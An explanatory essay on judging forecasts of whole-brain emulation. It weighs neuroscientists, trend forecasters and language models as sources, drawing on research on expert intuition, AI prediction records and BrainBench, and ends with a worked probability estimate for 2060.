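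Neither man was speaking entirely within his own field. Singularity Weblog's *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism* describes Jones as an experimental physicist who studies the structure of polymers and large biological molecules. He is better qualified to explain how proteins change shape than to judge how many of those changes affect a neuron's signals. Hanson worked in AI research before he became an economist. He says that "brain scientists" apply familiar design principles to brains. Many do, but a scientist can use those principles and still doubt that anyone will ever copy a brain.

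### Deferring to neuroscientists

During the 2009 argument, a reader named Lee Kelly jokingly asked Hanson whether he was an authority on when people should defer to experts. Nobody can settle this dispute by citing an authority, so each of the main positions has to be judged on its reasons.

The best reason to defer to neuroscientists is that they know of obstacles other people have never heard of. Most of these obstacles don't appear in any roadmap until an experiment fails, usually a neuroscientist's. Neuroscientists would also benefit greatly if emulation were close, because it would bring their field money and attention. Their lack of excitement therefore deserves more weight than the indifference of people with no stake. Cowen added that he had no reason to think the profession was hopelessly corrupt or politicised.

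Neuroscientists disagree, so anyone can find one to support either side. A reader of Kling's post linked to Markram's talk as the state of the art. A commenter on Myers's second post quoted Markram's ten-year forecast and described him as "a man who probably knows something about the complexity of the brain". Both deferred to a neuroscientist whose forecast failed. Both sides can even quote the same scientist. In Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*, a Georgia Tech researcher who studies perception fully expects mind uploading to become a reality but says "we're nowhere close".

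A defender of deference can answer that the authority belongs to the profession as a whole, not to its boldest member. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed the letter against the Human Brain Project, and a reader who gave them more weight than Markram would have judged that project correctly. For emulation in general, the 2024 survey comes closest to measuring the profession's view, and anyone who defers to it should accept its wide spread of dates as well as its median. This only partly answers the objection raised by Markram's case, because few of the respondents had worked on emulation, and combining their guesses doesn't supply knowledge that none of them had.

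### Trusting people who follow trends

A specialist who has spent years on one difficult step can easily judge the whole problem by it, and rarely has to estimate how much better everyone's tools will be in twenty years. A trend forecaster doesn't need to know how the next improvement will work, only that improvements have continued at a steady rate. Novella, no admirer of Kurzweil, agreed that people who allow for acceleration predict information technology better than those who don't.

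He also gave the best objection, which is that some problems get harder as fast as the tools get better. To use his own illustrative figure, suppose each further 1% of improvement takes ten times as much work as the last, while the tools double in power every year. Each 1% then takes

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years

so exponential growth in the tools produces only steady progress in the result, and another 30% would take a century. Reading the genome wasn't like this, because the last tenth was no harder than the first. Novella's counterexample was speech recognition, Kurzweil's own speciality, where accuracy had fallen well short of his predictions. (It then improved quickly. By 2017 neural networks made about as few mistakes as professional transcribers on a standard test of telephone conversations, so the slowdown would have misled a forecaster too.)

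Trend forecasters can answer the objection by measuring finished work instead of tools. The cost of mapping one neuron, for example, already reflects whatever made the job harder. But they cannot answer Myers's complaint about the missing baseline where no such measure exists, as with understanding the brain.

### Judging the argument instead of the person

People trust experts because experts usually have good reasons for what they say. The LessWrong reader who said that argument screens off authority was claiming that once the reasons are public, the expert's standing adds nothing:

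P(claim is true | argument and speaker's standing) = P(claim is true | argument)

This principle works well for Myers's remark about speed. Anyone who has written a simulation can see the error in it, and expertise in biology doesn't make it correct. The principle also protects outsiders with good arguments from critics who would rather discuss irrelevant matters, such as the outsiders' taste in novels.

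The equation holds only for a reader who can assess the whole argument, including whatever the speaker left out. In 2012 a reader could have followed all of Myers's reasoning about fixation without thinking of sending the fixative through the blood vessels. A specialist is much more likely to notice such an omission. Laypeople may also mistake skill in debate for a good argument. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) says that its author turned down Hanson's offer of a debate, mostly because he hates debating in real time, and that readers might want to take this into account, which would mean judging the person again.

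Supporters of the principle can take their facts from specialists and check the reasoning themselves. Several LessWrong readers did this when they accepted what Myers said about tissue and rejected what he said about computing. Readers can also wait for a reply from a hostile specialist, who is more likely than a layperson to notice an omission. Waiting doesn't always work, though. Hanson and Jones criticised each other at length, and an outsider who read the whole exchange would still have had to decide which of them understood neurons better.

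### Trusting nobody without a record

CJ Smith, another of Kling's readers, thought that experts must earn deference through a history of being right "with respect to the matter at hand", and that a degree or years of study aren't enough. This rule applies equally to professors and futurists. Readers can use it without following a technical argument or guessing at anyone's motives, and it would have kept people from deferring to either Markram or Kurzweil.

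But nobody has a long enough record on this subject. Suppose a forecaster is right 70% of the time on questions where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It would take about 37 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting that skill, with no more than a 5% risk of mistaking a lucky guesser for a skilled forecaster. At one scorable forecast a year, starting now, collecting those results would take until the 2060s. Kurzweil has four clear results on the brain from a quarter of a century. A funder who has to decide this year whether to pay for a connectome can't wait for a longer record, and would have no probability to use if they trusted nobody.

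A weaker form of the rule still holds. A forecaster without a record can contribute an estimate, but readers should treat it as very uncertain, however eminent the forecaster. Forecasts of short-term milestones, such as the number of neurons a laboratory will have proofread by next year, would build a record much faster than forecasts of when human emulation will arrive. They would also test sceptics fairly. Kling offered to bet without naming terms, Cowen gave no probability, and Myers's forecast for 2020 was so safe that getting it right proves very little.

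## Which experts can answer which question

When a forecaster has no useful track record, a reader can ask whether their work could have taught them to make this kind of forecast. Psychologists have studied this question in nurses, firefighters, stockbrokers and many other professions. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that experts become good at making decisions, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

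### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong. They expected to disagree when they began writing *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that signs people can observe now reliably indicate what will happen later, and the expert must have long practice in that environment with quick, clear feedback.

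Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because the infection has early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, buyers would already have moved the price.

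The same person can meet the conditions for one task and fail them for another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think expertise is fractionated in most professions, and that neither the experts nor the people watching them can easily tell which tasks the experts are skilled at. Confidence doesn't help, because people feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one.

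Someone who runs a connectomics laboratory learns every month how long proofreading took, so they should be good at predicting how long it will take next month. But neither they nor anyone else has ever found out whether a forecast of human emulation was right. Some of the feedback they do get on such forecasts may even be misleading, for example when a funder rewards them for predicting an early date long before anyone can show that it was wrong.

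Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their conditions don't apply directly to a calculated date. But where there are no data, the inputs to the calculation are intuitions, like Sandberg's guess about how long it would take to learn to interpret a scan.

### Long-range forecasts and simple formulas

The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' long-range forecasts of political and economic events, and published the results in 2005. As Kahneman and Klein summarise them, the experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the experts, and ask whether anyone could have known how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

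This applies fully to some parts of an emulation forecast and hardly at all to others. Whether a government will spend $100 billion on a brain map in the 2040s is a long-range political forecast, and a neuroscientist has no special ability to make it. The cost of tracing a neuron changes much more regularly, because it depends on physics and software, and it has a record going back to 1986. Tetlock found people who predicted world events well in later forecasting tournaments, but most of those questions were settled within about a year, which is another reason to ask forecasters for milestones.

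Simple formulas often do better than experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat professionals in 63, did about equally well in 65 and lost in 8. In an older experiment, 29 clinicians used test profiles to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. A researcher then built a formula for each clinician based on how they seemed to weigh the test scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time, while people often reach different conclusions when given the same information twice.

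This is a modest argument for models like Sandberg's, since a model built from someone's guesses may be more reliable than the date that person would name if asked directly. But Kahneman and Klein also say that a formula needs a complete enough list of variables, a body of similar cases, and conditions that won't change. Nobody has such a body of cases for emulation, so Sandberg's model can't correct his guesses, though it can make them consistent.

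### What Armstrong and Sotala found about AI forecasts

People have been predicting human-level AI for much longer than emulation, so there are more forecasts to study. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to one year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

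The predicted dates varied so widely that gaps of fifty years were common. About a third of the experts' predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

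Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, is wrong. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on another basis, such as a model. Several people, including Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeats the finding, so anyone who cites that article for it repeats the error.

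Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's actual field:

| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ. People who had chosen to work on human-level AI expected it soonest, and other AI researchers were more cautious, though the table can't show which group was right. The same may be true of emulation, where the few people who work on it give earlier dates than neuroscientists in general.

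Armstrong and Sotala's advice on judging a forecast doesn't depend on the mistaken column. They prefer forecasts that split the problem into parts and test some of them against data. They also distinguish "grind", work that money and effort will reliably finish, from "insight", new ideas that nobody can schedule. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, and even video games, which need a lot of creative work, rarely come out extremely late. Proving a famous conjecture takes insight, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will do it.

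By these standards, Armstrong and Sotala rate the emulation forecasts in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap highly. The roadmap makes predictions that people can test along the way, and they consider it one of the few forecasts to argue convincingly that grind, or sustained effort, is enough. They thank Sandberg and Bostrom for advice, and Armstrong worked at the same institute as both. Their rating is fair for scanning and computing but too generous for the rules by which neurons respond and change, because finding those rules may take ideas as well as effort.

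Splitting a problem into parts doesn't guarantee a good forecast either, as one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples shows. In 1955 four leading researchers proposed the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They had built computers and programs, and had divided their plan well into parts. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy and predicted that its optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, yet Dreyfus was right. They picked these cases for their fame, so the cases can't show how often outsiders forecast better than insiders.

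### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice could judge between two experts who disagree, without knowing enough to check what either says. He thought the novice could use five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and other experts' opinions of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

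Arguments can help a novice judge experts a little, even when the novice can't follow the details, because the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other keeps avoiding them. Credentials help less with emulation than in medicine, because nobody has a qualification in emulation and a degree in neuroscience covers only part of the problem.

Goldman argues that extra experts add weight only if they judge independently. A thousand followers who repeat whatever their guru believes are no better evidence than one. This matters in a field as small as brain emulation. The contributors' page of *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists 40 expert collaborators, and seven of them are Ed Boyden of MIT and members of his laboratory. They may well disagree with one another, but because they work together, their views shouldn't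 count as seven separate opinions.

Interests are easier to check. The same page lists two people from Eon Systems and the founder of E11 Bio, whose work would benefit from optimism about emulation, but it also lists Srinivas Turaga, who publicly criticised Eon's fly. Excluding everyone with a stake would exclude most people who have ever scanned a brain, so it makes more sense to ask in which direction each person's stake is likely to bias their estimate.

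Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't check the calculation behind a predicted eclipse but can see whether the eclipse happens. With emulation, this works only for short-term forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues are less hopeful. They know of no evidence that people are good at choosing between rival experts, and think that when experts strongly disagree, it will usually be impossible to tell who is right. A layperson may do better to ask each expert only about the part of the forecast they get feedback on than to choose one expert for all of it.

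### Predicting experiments with BrainBench

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench to measure how well neuroscientists predict results in their own field. They took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, substantially changing the result but keeping the background and methods the same. A test-taker sees both versions and has to pick the real one, so guessing would score 50%.

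Language models don't need to be asked a question. The researchers measured how surprising each version was to the model, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each word or piece of a word in turn. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. If the two versions score 1.46 and 2.17, the first is the model's choice, and the gap between the scores measures its confidence.

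| Test-takers | Correct |
|---|---|
| 171 people with neuroscience expertise | 63.4% |
| The fifth of answers where people rated their own expertise highest | 66.2% |
| 15 language models, on average | 81.4% |

Most of the human participants were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff, and each judged about six abstracts. The models beat them in all five areas of neuroscience. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the altered result, so they must have used the background and methods as well.

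That doesn't mean they understood the experiments as a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models that were trained on scientific text in reverse order and also did very well on BrainBench. The test therefore seems to measure how well a model has learned the patterns in published papers. Those patterns contain real information about how experiments turn out, but they come from experiments people have already done.

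Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested whether people could still contribute. They combined human answers with those of three Llama 2 models on 100 test cases, weighting each answer by how confident the person or model was. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though the models were more accurate on their own, because people and models found different cases difficult. The benefit was no longer reliable when the researchers ignored confidence. They had chosen models and cases to keep the gap between people and models small, and these models were already old in 2025, so a person might add much less to a team of current ones.

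BrainBench doesn't show that a language model should predict when emulation will arrive, or that neuroscientists shouldn't. Each BrainBench question describes a study's methods and gives two possible results, one of which has already happened, and thousands of earlier papers describe similar experiments. Someone predicting when emulation will arrive has to think of everything that must happen first, including experiments nobody has designed and money nobody has offered. Yáñez and colleagues could set their weights using hundreds of answers they had already marked. There are no marked answers for emulation dates, so nobody knows how much weight to give a neuroscientist, a futurist or a language model.

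The method could still be useful on a smaller question. Before a laboratory tests whether a worm model improves when it includes neuropeptides, neuroscientists and language models could predict the result and give a confidence level. After fifty such experiments, people would know whose opinion on the critical scale to take seriously.

### Six questions and who can answer them

| Question | People with relevant experience | Feedback they get | Likely bias |
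|---|---|---|---|
| How much detail does a copy need? | Cell physiologists; modellers who test models against animals | Slow, and a failed model rarely shows what was missing | Treating the level they study as the one that matters |
| What will scanning cost? | Connectomics engineers; managers of proofreading teams | Good: hours and dollars for every finished volume | Assuming that their own method will work at full scale |
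| When can anyone record enough activity? | Builders of microscopes and electrodes | Good in small animals, poor for whole mammal brains | Counting cells and ignoring how long the recording lasts |
| When will computers be ready? | Chip engineers; teams that run large simulations | Good: measured speed, memory and price | Assuming simple neurons and ideal running speeds |
| Will anyone pay? | Programme managers; people who study science budgets | Clear decisions, but very few on this scale | Applicants expect support; funders overrate their own patience |
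| How late will the whole project be? | People who have run or audited large research projects | Clear, but only after years | Insiders picture the plan going well |

Neuroscientists are best placed to judge how much detail an emulation needs, although feedback on that question is poor. Forecasters who extrapolate trends can contribute most on scanning and computing, where they have prices to track, but they need an engineer to tell them when a trend is about to hit a limit. Neither group has much experience relevant to funding.

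Armstrong and Sotala point out that managers estimate a project's length quite well if they aren't working on it themselves. They cite a 1994 article by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, who asked students when they would finish their theses. On average the students expected to take 34 days and took about 55. A thesis is a small project, and its author has usually written long essays before. Nobody has built a brain emulation, so an insider's schedule probably needs a bigger correction than the students' estimates did.

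The 40 collaborators named in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* include leading specialists in scanning, recording and simulation. Very few were included for their experience running large projects. One who has that experience, Richie Kohman, is listed as having co-led MICrONS and now works for Eon. The group is therefore more reliable on what a microscope can do than on when a billion-dollar programme would finish.

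Klein's "premortem" is a quick way to get some of the missing knowledge from insiders. A team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Organisers could ask specialists to imagine that it is 2060 and nobody has emulated a human brain. The microscope builders and the physiologists would probably give different reasons, and a forecaster could check whether the model included them all.

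### A worked example for 2060

Suppose someone wants the chance that a human emulation, memories included, will exist by the end of 2060. If it has to come from a scan of one person's brain plus general knowledge of how human neurons behave, then

P(emulation) = P(enough) × P(data if enough) × P(finished if enough and data)

"Enough" means such a scan, with recordings from other people's brains, in theory contains the necessary information. "Data" means a team has all of this for one human brain by the end of 2060. "Finished" means the emulation also works and has passed its tests by then.

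The first input can come from the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024, whose median estimate for an animal was 40%. A forecaster might use the same figure for a human. No group has published the other two inputs, so the figures for them are illustrative. Someone who extends the past trend in mapping costs would expect a human connectome to become affordable in 2059 at the earliest, and might put the probability of getting the data at 10%. Someone who believes the connectomics laboratories' projections would expect it to become affordable in the 2030s, and might put the probability at 50% after allowing for funding and for the recordings.

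| Input | Data estimate from the past trend | Data estimate from the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Enough | 40% | 40% |
| Data if enough | 10% | 50% |
| Finished if enough and data | 30% | 30% |
| Emulation by 2060 | 1.2% | 6% |

Changing the source of one input multiplies the answer by five. The gap would be wider if the last input reflected when the data arrive, because a team would have twenty years to make the emulation work if it got its map in 2040 but only two if it got the map in 2058. Lowering the last input to 15% in the first column and raising it to 50% in the second changes the answers to 0.6% and 10%.

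Replacing one input with the answer to a different question can also change the other inputs. The same neuroscientists gave 62% if researchers also had recordings from the brain they were copying. Using 62% in place of 40% seems to improve the odds, but the data must then include detailed recordings from that person's own brain cells. If that requirement cuts the chance of having the data from 50% to 5%, the result falls from 6% to about 0.9%.

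The survey's dates offer a rough check on the results above. At least half the respondents thought the chance of human emulation wouldn't reach 10% until about 2075 or later, so they would presumably put it at 10% or less for 2060. All the results above are 10% or less, so the check can't help choose between them. A forecaster could also replace the last two inputs with Sandberg's model, which gives a 40% chance by 2064 if emulation is feasible. Multiplying that by the neuroscientists' 40% gives 16%, which is higher than most of them would accept.

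The 40% may depend on whom the forecaster asks. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that people's answers about emulation correlated with their answers about decoding memories (a correlation of 0.52), and the decoding answers had peaks near 10% and 75%. If opinion on emulation is split the same way, taking the first input from the higher group instead of the lower would multiply the result by 7.5, a larger change than switching between cost trends made.
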